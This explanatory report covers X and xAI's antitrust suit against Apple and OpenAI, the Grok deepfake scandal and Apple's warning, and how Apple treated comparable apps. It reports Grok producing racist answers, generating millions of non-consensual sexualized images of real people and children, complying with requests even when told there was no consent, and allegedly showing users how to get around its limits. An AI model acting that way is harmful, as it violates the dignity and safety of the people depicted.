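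Grok's output also contradicted Musk. In an answer that Lovejoy reprinted, the chatbot cited DeepSeek and Perplexity and concluded that "Sam Altman is right". The answer was embarrassing for xAI but is weak evidence, since chatbots can get such things wrong. The chart positions are easy to check directly.

Apple could still, in theory, have pushed Grok down from third place to fifth while letting a very popular app like DeepSeek reach the top. X and xAI have not published evidence that Apple did this.

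In its statement about its curated lists, which 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk’s antitrust lawsuit* quotes at more length, Apple didn't say what its "objective criteria" are, so Musk's question about the "Must Have" list remains unanswered. Apple did say it aims to offer "safe discovery", which BGR read as a possible dig at Grok. In July 2025 Grok had produced racist and antisemitic answers, and in August xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content. These are good reasons not to recommend an app, but BGR was guessing at Apple's motives, and these reasons less easily explain why X was also missing from the list.

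X and xAI cite Grok's high position in the charts to argue that Apple's editors should have featured the app. But the ranking also helps Apple, because it shows that Grok could become one of the country's most downloaded apps without the editors' help. Any harm from the "Must Have" list must therefore be limited to the extra downloads that a recommendation would have brought.

Altman responded by accusing Musk of manipulating X's algorithm to "hurt competitors". The Grok answer that Lovejoy reprinted mentions reports from 2023 that Musk had X's algorithm changed to promote his own posts. Those reports support only part of Altman's accusation, because promoting his own posts is different from suppressing a competitor's. Even if Altman was entirely right, Musk would be a hypocrite, but that would have no bearing on whether Apple's charts were fair.

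### Why the case stayed in Fort Worth

Pittman doubted from the start that the lawsuit belonged in his court. Apple and OpenAI are Californian companies, and the events in the complaint had little to do with Fort Worth. On 1 October, the day after the motions to dismiss, he ordered the parties to explain the connection. He also asked them to address the usual factors for transferring a case, such as witness convenience, access to evidence and local interest in the dispute. Apple and OpenAI had until 9 October to ask for a transfer.

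X and xAI wanted to keep the case where it was and stressed the court's speed, according to *X, XAI Say Texas Best, Fastest Court For OpenAI-Apple Suit* (Koenig, 2025). Apple wrote that the plaintiffs "had no business filing this case in this Division", but that the circumstances did not warrant a transfer, as MLex's *Apple, OpenAI dispute relevance of venue in X's US antitrust suit* (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the Northern District of California. Neither Apple nor OpenAI filed a motion to transfer it.

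On 16 October Pittman kept the case, in an order published as *X Corp. v. Apple, Inc* by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, although he found "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. One of the plaintiffs' best points was that Apple sells iPhones there and OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, but he observed that this would make every court district in the country suitable. Quoting an earlier ruling of his own, he wrote that "Venue is not a continental breakfast," meaning that plaintiffs can't choose where to sue on a whim.

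The judge kept the case anyway, writing that he saw "no other option". His reasons were that the defendants had not asked for a transfer, that judges owe some respect to a plaintiff's choice of court, and that recent Fifth Circuit decisions, which he has to follow, had made transfers much harder to justify.

Pittman then spent much of the order jokingly promoting Fort Worth. He encouraged the companies to move their headquarters there, since they all seemed to want to litigate in the city, and added a footnote linking to its services for businesses. He also noted that Fort Worth's judges handle two to three times as many cases as those in Dallas, which is in the same district, so he had a practical reason to object to more cases from companies based elsewhere.

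The order was a success for Musk's companies because they kept the court they had chosen. It did not address whether Apple and OpenAI broke the law, and Pittman's irritation with the choice of Fort Worth does not show how he viewed the antitrust claims.

That day he also scheduled the trial for a four-week period beginning on 19 October 2026 and gave the parties until 22 May 2026 to finish discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). The trial would start less than 14 months after the complaint, which is fast for a large antitrust case. The trial date later changed, but in October 2025 the schedule left the companies about seven months to gather evidence on two markets, with the motions to dismiss still undecided.

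### The ruling of 13 November 2025

In his order denying the motions, Pittman wrote that he had thoroughly reviewed the filings and the law, and that the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. He added that the order "should not be construed as a judgment (or pre-judgment) on the merits". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that he didn't explain the decision and that he told both sides to file further papers setting out their positions.

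When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly show a violation of the law. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove them yet. If X and xAI allege that Apple shut out other chatbots under its deal with OpenAI, the judge must assume that's true even if he finds Apple more believable. But he can ignore conclusions stated without supporting facts, such as a claim that the deal was "anticompetitive."

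Pittman's order denying the motion to dismiss gave no reasons, so it shows only that he was unwilling to end the case on the complaint alone. It doesn't show that he thought the deal was exclusive, accepted the 55 percent estimate, or agreed with the plaintiffs' definition of exclusive dealing. It also doesn't show which of the defendants' arguments he found weak and which he left for later. All ten counts went forward, including the speculative claim about smartphone prices and the stronger one about chatbots.

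The remark about summary judgment is the only real clue to Pittman's thinking. It suggests that he saw the case as a dispute about facts, which is reasonable for several of the arguments. The contract and the companies' conduct would show whether the deal was exclusive, and Apple's and OpenAI's records would show how many prompts went through Siri. That view is less convincing for Apple's claim that no court had ever accepted the plaintiffs' theory of exclusive dealing, which is a question of law that he could have answered in November without further evidence.

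He had good reason to consider it then. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 antitrust case, the Supreme Court tightened the standard for complaints, partly because antitrust discovery is so expensive that defendants may settle weak claims to avoid it. A judge who leaves the hard questions for summary judgment gets a fuller record, but the defendants have to pay for discovery before he rules on them.

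The denial was still a victory for X and xAI. Defendants usually can't appeal such a ruling until the case is over, so Apple and OpenAI had to answer the complaint and turn over documents to a competitor.

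## Why did Apple threaten to remove Grok, and how did that dispute end?

About six weeks after Pittman let the antitrust case go ahead, Grok began posting large numbers of sexualized images of real people on X. Apple concluded that both the X app and the Grok app broke its rules, rejected updates to Grok and warned xAI that it could remove the app. By 30 January 2026 Apple had approved a revised version, so it never carried out the threat. After that, researchers and reporters kept finding sexual deepfakes made with Grok.

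### What Grok was producing

In December 2025 xAI let Grok's account on X edit photos. A user could reply to someone else's picture and ask for a change, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. People used this to make women, and some children, appear naked or nearly so. A single post on X replaced several steps that older tools required. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that an abuser using those tools had to find a suitable program, upload a photo, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere else.

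Use of the feature soared on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. The article gives two estimates of how many were sexualized, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group. Two more estimates come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European research group AI Forensics, and from a one-day count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

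| Who made the estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X, without filtering for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Counted the sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images that Grok posted on X | About 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
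| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Analysed a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and scaled up the result | 65% of 4.6 million, or about 3 million, were sexualized, including about 23,000 of children |

The estimates are fairly close. Oh's count comes to about 160,000 images a day, compared with averages of 200,000 in the Times's estimate and 270,000 in CCDH's, which includes images of men and children. Oh also found that the other top five websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour.

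CCDH's figure for children is less certain than its total because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definitions matter more than its sampling. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the users' requests, or established whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images were therefore not strictly sexual deepfakes. Most of them probably did show people who had not consented, since AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts.

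The estimates count images rather than victims, and users could make many images of the same person. None of these studies supports the estimate in Sherman's (2026) *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Grok's users had sexualized 3.5 million people.

All four estimates cover only what Grok posted on X. People could also make images privately in Grok's app and on its website, and AI Forensics, citing a Wired investigation, noted that some of these were far more explicit. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the Grok app, which Apple later threatened to remove.

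### The demand to remove both apps

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, published a letter to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai of Google. They asked the companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores "until X's policy violations are addressed", as ARY News' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* reported.

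The senators wrote that ignoring X's behaviour "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine what Apple and Google tell courts about the safety of their stores, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. They contrasted the companies' inaction with their quick removal of apps for reporting immigration raids.

MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) noted that X had by then limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Five days later, a group of women's rights, child safety and digital rights organizations also asked Google to act, in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

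The scandal seems to have brought Grok new users. Grok rose from 44th in the iOS App Store on the day after Christmas to fourth soon after the senators wrote, according to Sherwood News.

### Apple's letter of 30 January

Apple made no public comment in January. It answered the senators on 30 January in a letter that NBC News obtained and reported on in mid-April. Two accounts of that report, 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, give the following sequence:

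1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok. It found both apps in violation of its guidelines and told the developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. The developers submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok "remained out of compliance".
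4. Apple rejected the Grok update and told xAI that it had to make further changes "or the app could be removed from the App Store".
5. After more discussions and more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

9to5Mac quotes Apple directly on everything from the revised versions onward, but the first contact and the first rejection are known only from NBC News's description of the letter. "Threatened" is also NBC's word, and it fairly describes a warning that an app could be removed.

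According to The Next Web's opening summary, Grok passed on its second submission. But the article describes two rejections, so the version that passed must have been at least the third.

Apple wrote that X had substantially *resolved* its violations, but only that Grok had substantially *improved*. Read literally, this means Apple approved a version of Grok that it didn't regard as fully fixed, though the difference may just be loose wording.

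Neither company has disclosed when Apple first contacted xAI, when xAI submitted each version, what the moderation plan contained or which changes satisfied Apple. It is also unclear whether the warning came with a deadline. Apple described the approval in its letter, so the exchange was over by 30 January and probably lasted about a month at most.

Apple's warning gave it more leverage than its rejections, which left the old version of Grok in the store. A chatbot's image filters usually run on the developer's servers, so xAI could probably have tightened or loosened them without Apple's approval. Rejecting an update would therefore not by itself have stopped Grok from making any images, and xAI could have loosened the filters after Apple approved an update.

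### Which rules did Grok break?

The senators cited section 1.1.4 of the App Store Review Guidelines, which bars sexual or pornographic material. According to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, they also pointed out that Apple reserves the right to remove apps that are "offensive" or "just plain creepy". Those words come from the general ban on objectionable content that opens section 1.1.

Only the senators are known to have cited section 1.1.4 of the guidelines. The published passages of Apple's letter contain no section number. The Next Web connects Apple's finding with the ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, which is also in section 1.1, but doesn't quote Apple as relying on that ban. Apple's demand for a moderation plan would also fit section 1.2, which requires apps with user-generated content to have a way to filter objectionable material.

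This gap makes Apple's decision hard to check. Section 1.1.4 describes a fairly specific kind of material, but the general ban uses words like "offensive" and "upsetting", which Apple can apply to almost anything. If Apple relied on that ban, outsiders have no clear standard for judging why X passed and Grok failed.

### How xAI's restrictions fit the sequence

X announced its main restrictions in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers, DW reported. xAI would also block such images where they are illegal, according to PBS.

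AI Forensics criticized the first step because X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Subscribers made 22 percent of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues reported that the limit still significantly reduced the total number of images.

The restrictions applied to Grok on X. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private. The most likely reason Apple judged the two apps differently is that X had announced a fix for its own service, while the Grok app had no equivalent.

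If that is right, Apple would have judged the two apps after the announcement of 14 January and sent the removal warning in the second half of the month. It may then have approved Grok in the last week or so of January, though the approved version could still have allowed some of what the Times described.

The known facts don't establish the claim in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* that Apple "was in fact the instigator of the changes". xAI was under pressure from many sides before 14 January. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an inquiry on 12 January, and Grok was blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia the same day, according to AI Forensics. California announced an investigation on the day X introduced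 its second set of restrictions.

Any of these could have prompted the changes on X. Apple more likely prompted the later changes in the Grok app, because it rejected the app until xAI made them.

### Did the restrictions work?

They greatly reduced the number of sexualized images on X but did not stop them. AI Forensics found that fewer than 10 percent of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the end of December. Most of the drop therefore came before X's second announcement, and the subscriber limit may explain part of it.

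The second announcement was slower to take effect. The next day, the Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block was not yet working. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's account was largely not responding to the most common requests but still made some milder images.

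Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualized images, even when they warned it that the person shown had not consented (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused comparable requests, according to *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

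That is a fall from 82 to 67 percent, which could be due to chance with so few requests. The test measured how Grok responded when asked, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users asked. It is also unclear how the test relates to Apple's decision, because Reuters published the results on 3 February, four days after Apple's letter, and the reporters may have run some or all of their tests before Apple approved the new version.

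The best evidence from after the approval comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March, using ten accounts that checked Grok's latest replies at random times. About 50,000 of the conversations included an image made by Grok that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely to contain sexualized images of real people made at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with retrievable images.

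In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Leaving those cases out gives a rate of 2.94 percent. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X's moderators may have deleted some of those images.

CCDH's 65 percent and the 3 percent reported by Fontana and colleagues measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem shrank. CCDH counted every sexualized image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. Their figure is also a share, so it doesn't give a total for X as a whole.

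Still, it shows that the practice continued for weeks after Apple had approved both apps, on most days in a low single-digit percentage of image conversations. It also concerns X, whose violations Apple considered substantially resolved, and not the Grok app.

A few people made many of the images. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half. xAI could have prevented much of the abuse by suspending a few accounts. Yet X claimed in April, in a statement that MacRumors quoted, that its safeguards included "continuous monitoring of public usage".

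In mid-April, alongside its story about Apple's letter, NBC News reported that it had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people posted publicly on X over the previous month. The volume was much lower than in January. According to iDrop News, Grok no longer seemed to comply with explicit requests to undress people, and none of the recent images NBC saw included obvious photos of children. However, some users had found other ways to ask Grok for such images.

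X responded that it and xAI "strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes". This rule for users covers only explicit images, and many of the images that NBC found were sexualized without being explicit. X neither confirmed nor disputed Apple's account in the part of the statement that MacRumors quoted.

A later Wired investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But researchers told Wired that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the number of images that "undress" real people.

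### What Google did

Google has not announced any action against Grok, and neither Google nor the senators have released a reply to the January letter. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but no such exchange has become public.

Google did issue a statement about the wider problem in April, though not about Grok, after a report that both app stores hosted numerous apps for making fake nudes. It had suspended many of them, and its "investigation and enforcement process is ongoing", according to Android Authority's *Google says it's investigating the 'nudify' app problem on the Play Store* (2026).

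### Was Apple too slow and too quiet?

iDrop News called Apple's response "rather timid" and argued that an app like this should have come down at once. The complaint has a broader version, which heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* summarized as a suspicion that Apple and Google go easy on apps from rich companies with a large audience.

In its letter, Apple responded to the charge that it did nothing. It said it had contacted both developers, rejected inadequate updates and used the threat of removal to get a better version of Grok. Apple approved Grok only after further changes, so the threat probably had some effect.

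The letter is weaker evidence that Apple acted quickly. Apple acted after complaints and press coverage, so its own checks apparently hadn't caught the problem, although xAI had offered a mode for adult content since August. Wyden's office cited researchers who had reportedly found that the Grok app had created more than 70 sexualized images of children since that month. It is not public whether Apple knew of this before January. The date Apple first contacted xAI is not public either, so Apple could have acted within days of the first reports or only after the senators wrote.

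There is a reasonable case for handling the matter privately, as Apple normally does with developers. A warning gives them a chance to fix an app without cutting off everyone who uses it for harmless purposes. But because Apple kept the matter secret, people went on downloading Grok, at one point the fourth most popular app in the store, without knowing until a leak in April that Apple considered it to be in breach of its rules.

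### After the approval

AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026) reported that Apple changed its guidelines in October 2026 to crack down on apps that make non-consensual sexual images, including apps that disguise what they do to pass review. Sherman, a campaign director at UltraViolet, which organized the January letter to Google, dismissed the change as close to "empty talk" because Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. The new wording gave Apple a clearer basis for acting against Grok, but Apple has not announced that it applies to Grok.

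On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI. The states allege that executives deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to win users, and that Grok can still make sexual images of people without their consent and tells users how to get around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on those claims.

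Grok was still in both app stores on 3 December 2026, when Sherman published her article, and no further removal warning from Apple had become public.

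## Did Apple treat Grok differently from other apps?

X and xAI accuse Apple of holding Grok back in the App Store, while critics of the January episode say Apple spared an app it should have removed. Both complaints can be checked against how Apple treated other apps that broke similar rules. Apple kept Grok in the store while xAI made several attempts to fix it, and said nothing in public. We would expect Apple to have been more lenient than this with comparable apps if the lawsuit is right, and stricter if the critics are.

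### The "nudify" apps of January 2026

The closest comparison is with nudify apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photo look naked. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for them while the Grok scandal was in the news, and published the results on 27 January. TTP is a research arm of the non-profit Campaign for Accountability, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

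For *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project searched each app store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that CNBC had shared. The researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body. They used only free features, and judged some apps without free features by the templates on their home screens.

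TTP counted 47 such apps in the App Store and 55 in Google's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. The count includes even apps that would only put a woman in a bikini.

Apple asked for the list, then told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned the developers of others that they risked removal if they didn't fix the violations. TTP counted 27 removals. On either count, Apple removed nearly 60 percent of the 47 apps and left 19 or 20 in the store. Grok was therefore treated better than most of these apps, but not uniquely, since some of the apps that stayed had received a warning much like xAI's.

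TTP doesn't explain how Apple chose between removal and a warning. The apps on the list were very different. Bodiva, with just over 10,000 downloads, had a template called "Show Off Body" that made the woman in a photo naked with one tap. DreamFace, with more than 10 million, was a general video generator that produced a topless video when a researcher typed a request for one. Grok is much more like DreamFace, so Apple's decisions about general-purpose generators would be the fairest comparison.

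### Later investigations

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) repeated its test in the spring with a stricter method. For *Dangerous by Design*, published on 15 April, its researchers entered seven search terms from new accounts and tested the first ten apps each time. Of the 46 different apps they tested in the App Store, 18 could digitally undress women. Apple removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). That makes 21 apps rather than 18, probably because TTP found nine more by following search terms that the App Store suggested.

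This time the researchers also tested Grok. The app blocked their attempts to undress the women, so TTP left it out of the count. This independently supports Apple's judgement that Grok had substantially improved, but the test was limited and only covered how the app handled uploaded pictures.

Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, an app that used xAI's technology, made a topless picture from one of the researchers' photos, which Grok had refused to do. Its developer in Tokyo said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content. He tightened the app's moderation settings, and its age rating went up from 16 to 18. The difference between the two apps' responses suggests that xAI had put stricter limits on its own app than on the image generator it supplied to other developers. Apple's January warning is only known to have covered the Grok app.

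Apple continued to remove nudify apps. PCWPlus' *Az Apple végre törli a vetkőztető appokat*, citing Wired, reported that San Francisco's city attorney identified eight of them in the App Store in July. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple removed several apps after the legal action. In August Apple removed one that Meta had been running ads for, according to *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026).

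In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) listed 135 apps that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download from Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple removed 25 of them during the research and Google removed six, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article. An Apple spokesperson objected that some of the apps were mainstream editing tools with "legitimate, widely used functionality" and could not make deepfakes.

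Most of these removals followed a tip from researchers, journalists or officials, and Apple likewise contacted xAI after complaints and press coverage. Apple's slowness to notice Grok's problem is poor evidence of favouritism, because it was also slow to notice the same problem in small apps.

### Senator Ossoff's questions

On 1 April 2026 Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to Tim Cook about nudify apps. He sent similar inquiries to Google, Meta, Amazon and X, according to the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online*. His letter to Apple, released by the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), cites press coverage of Grok in its footnotes but asks about nudify apps in general. Among other things, he wanted to know:

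- how many people Apple employs to help identify such apps
- how many user reports about them Apple had received in the past year, and what it did in response
- how many such apps Apple had found through its own processes, and against how many it had acted

Ossoff asked for answers by 1 May. Full answers to the last question would show how often Apple catches these apps without outside help, and how often it warns the developer instead of removing the app. But he didn't ask how long Apple gives developers to fix a problem, or whether large developers get longer, so even full answers wouldn't settle whether Apple treated Grok differently.

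The three senators who had written about Grok in January sent letters about nudify apps on 18 November, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). Apple disputed their claim that teenagers could still get the apps from its store, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026).

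### The apps for reporting immigration agents

The senators contrasted Apple's inaction on Grok with its quick removal of other apps. The best known of these was ICEBlock, which let iPhone users anonymously report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents within five miles. It launched in April 2025 and reached first place in the App Store in July, according to Blavity.

Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps on 2 October 2025, after the Trump administration contacted it (Kapoor, 2025, *Apple pulls ICE tracking apps after Trump admin request*). ICEBlock's developer wrote that he had "just received a message" saying the app had been removed because of "objectionable content" (Associated Press, 2025). He mentioned no earlier warning. In an email quoted by PrimeTimer, Apple cited information from law enforcement and objected to the app's "purpose", which was to give the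 location of officers.

Apple's best answer to the senators is that the problem with ICEBlock was its purpose, which left the developer little to fix. xAI could block certain images and still have a chatbot, but ICEBlock without the reports would have been an empty map. This doesn't explain why Apple approved the app and left it up for about six months, including when it was at the top of the charts. The app's purpose was the same in October, but by then the government had asked Apple to act. The case shows that Apple can remove a very popular app without negotiating, and that a request from the administration probably influences Apple more than one from three opposition senators.

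### Tumblr and Parler

Apple has also removed large social networks over what their users posted, and later let them back.

Tumblr, a blogging network then owned by the telecommunications company Verizon, disappeared from the App Store on 16 November 2018. At first Tumblr said only that it was "working to resolve the issue with the iOS app", according to Silicon Republic's *Tumblr removed from App Store because of child abuse material* (2018). Three days later, CNET reported that the app had been removed because photos of child sexual abuse had got past Tumblr's filters, as Meyer (2018) recounted in *Apple Pulled the Tumblr App Without Explanation*.

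Tumblr then announced a ban on all adult content from 17 December. Apple had restored the app by 13 December, before the ban took effect. Engadget (2018) said it wasn't clear whether the ban had persuaded Apple.

Apple privately warned Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, before removing it, but the warning leaked. Gurman (2021) reports in *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store* that two days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating posts, and removed it the next day. In a letter to two Republican members of Congress that April, Apple (2021) said it had set a short deadline because the posts were serious, there was a risk of further harm, and it had notified Parler of similar failures "on multiple occasions".

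Apple told Parler on 14 April that it would approve a revised app. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Parler returned to the store on 17 May, a little over four months after its removal.

| Case | Notice before removal | Time to act | In the store during repairs? | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr, 2018 | None known | None known | No, absent for about four weeks | Cause emerged in the press after three days |
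| Parler, 2021 | Private warning, after earlier notices | 24 hours | No, absent for about four months | Warning leaked; Apple later explained itself to Congress |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | None known | None known | No repair attempted | Apple confirmed the removal at once |
| Nudify apps, January 2026 | None known for the 27 or 28 removed; others warned | Not public | Yes, for those only warned | Apple gave CNBC a total |
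| Grok, January 2026 | Private warning; never removed | Not public, probably a month at most | Yes | Secret until April |

The comparison with Parler is the most awkward for Apple. Apple asked both Parler and xAI for a moderation plan. It removed Parler after one inadequate answer, but let xAI try again after rejecting two of its updates. Parler's record explains part of the difference. Apple had complained to Parler before and noted that the company had at times said it didn't want to moderate content at all, whereas xAI was submitting changes.

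### Why the well-known cases can mislead

Tumblr, Parler and ICEBlock are well-known cases because Apple removed them, so comparing Grok with them will tend to make it look more favoured than it was. When Apple privately warns a large developer and the developer fixes the problem, the public normally doesn't find out. Grok's warning would have stayed private too if Apple's letter to the senators hadn't leaked. There may be dozens of similar warnings or almost none.

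TTP's lists have a different bias. They contain apps that appeared in searches for words like "undress", or that journalists already suspected, so an unusually high share were probably designed for abuse. Apple has less reason to be patient with apps built for abuse than with a chatbot that most people use for other things.

How differently Apple treated Grok depends on whether Grok counts as a nudify app. EPIC, a privacy group that joined a coalition asking state attorneys general to act against the app stores, called Grok the "most infamous example" of these apps. TTP didn't count it as one in April, because by then Grok refused the researchers' requests. The label was easier to defend in early January, given what Grok was posting on X. But a general-purpose app can also do more damage than a dedicated nudify app, because it has more users and they don't have to look for a tool made for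 abuse.

### Was the chance to repair a privilege?

Apple's letter about Parler supports the view that its treatment of Grok was normal. Apple wrote that it usually tells developers what is wrong and asks for a revised version, or gives them a period in which to comply. It was reviewing more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejecting about 40 percent. About 80 percent of the rejected apps passed after changes. Most of those rejections were for bugs and crashes, which have little to do with Grok. But Apple also rejected about 30,000 apps in 2020 under its rules on objectionable and user-generated content, and it eventually approved most of them.

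However, these figures cover submissions, and rejecting an update left the faulty version of Grok available. Tumblr and Parler also got a chance to fix their apps, but the apps were out of the store in the meantime. The critics can therefore accept that Apple normally lets developers fix their apps and still object that Grok stayed available while xAI did so.

Heise online noted that Meta's apps had already raised the suspicion that Apple is easier on rich developers. Apple has a motive, since it takes up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, though critics have exaggerated the sums. Sherman wrote that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". That figure is TTP's estimate of what the 135 apps earned worldwide, so the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and some of the apps may be the ordinary editing tools that Apple described. Tumblr is a counterexample,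 because Apple removed it even though its owner, Verizon, was rich.

Apple could also argue that removing Grok would have protected few people. TTP found that nudify apps kept working on its test phones after the stores had removed them, and people could still have used Grok on the web and inside X. Threatening to remove Grok may have won more concessions from xAI than removing it would have. But this argument applies to almost any online service, including Parler. Apple pointed out that iPhone users could still use Parler's website.

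On balance, Apple was more patient with Grok than with Tumblr, Parler or most of the apps on TTP's January list. Grok's other uses and xAI's willingness to make changes could explain this, but so could the size of Grok's owner. Telling these explanations apart would require Apple to disclose how it treated small general-purpose apps with the same fault.

### Does any of this help the lawsuit?

There is very little evidence in these cases that Apple was harder on Grok than on other apps. ChatGPT matters most for the lawsuit, and in Reuters's tests it refused the kind of request that Grok often fulfilled, so Apple did not have the same reason to warn OpenAI.

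TTP's searches are slight evidence against the claim that Apple pushes Grok down in App Store search results. In January, Grok was the first ordinary result for "nudify", just below an advertisement. But that result doesn't show how Grok ranked in searches for "chatbot" or "AI assistant", where a bias towards ChatGPT would matter.

X and xAI also allege that Apple delayed its reviews of Grok's updates. Those review times can at least be compared with Apple's own figures. In 2021, Apple wrote that it reviewed about half of all apps within 24 hours and the vast majority within 48. If routine Grok updates regularly waited a week, that would be much better evidence of unequal treatment than anything in the deepfake affair.

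## What did the fight over evidence before trial establish?

Apple normally keeps records such as its review times for Grok inside the company. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand them through discovery if they are relevant to a claim or defence and the work of producing them is proportional to the needs of the case.

Pittman referred many of the disputes about these limits to Hal Ray, a magistrate judge who handles pretrial matters in the same court. Ray decided which files the companies had to search. He did not decide whether the ChatGPT deal was exclusive or whether it harmed anyone, although some of his rulings affected how easily X and xAI could prove either.

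### OpenAI's source code

On 5 January 2026 X and xAI asked the court to make OpenAI hand over its source code. They wanted to answer a defence that Grok could not technically have been built into the iPhone. If that was true, Apple could not have connected Grok to Siri even without the OpenAI deal, so the deal would not have harmed xAI there. They also wanted to show that the iPhone could work with several companies' chatbots at once.

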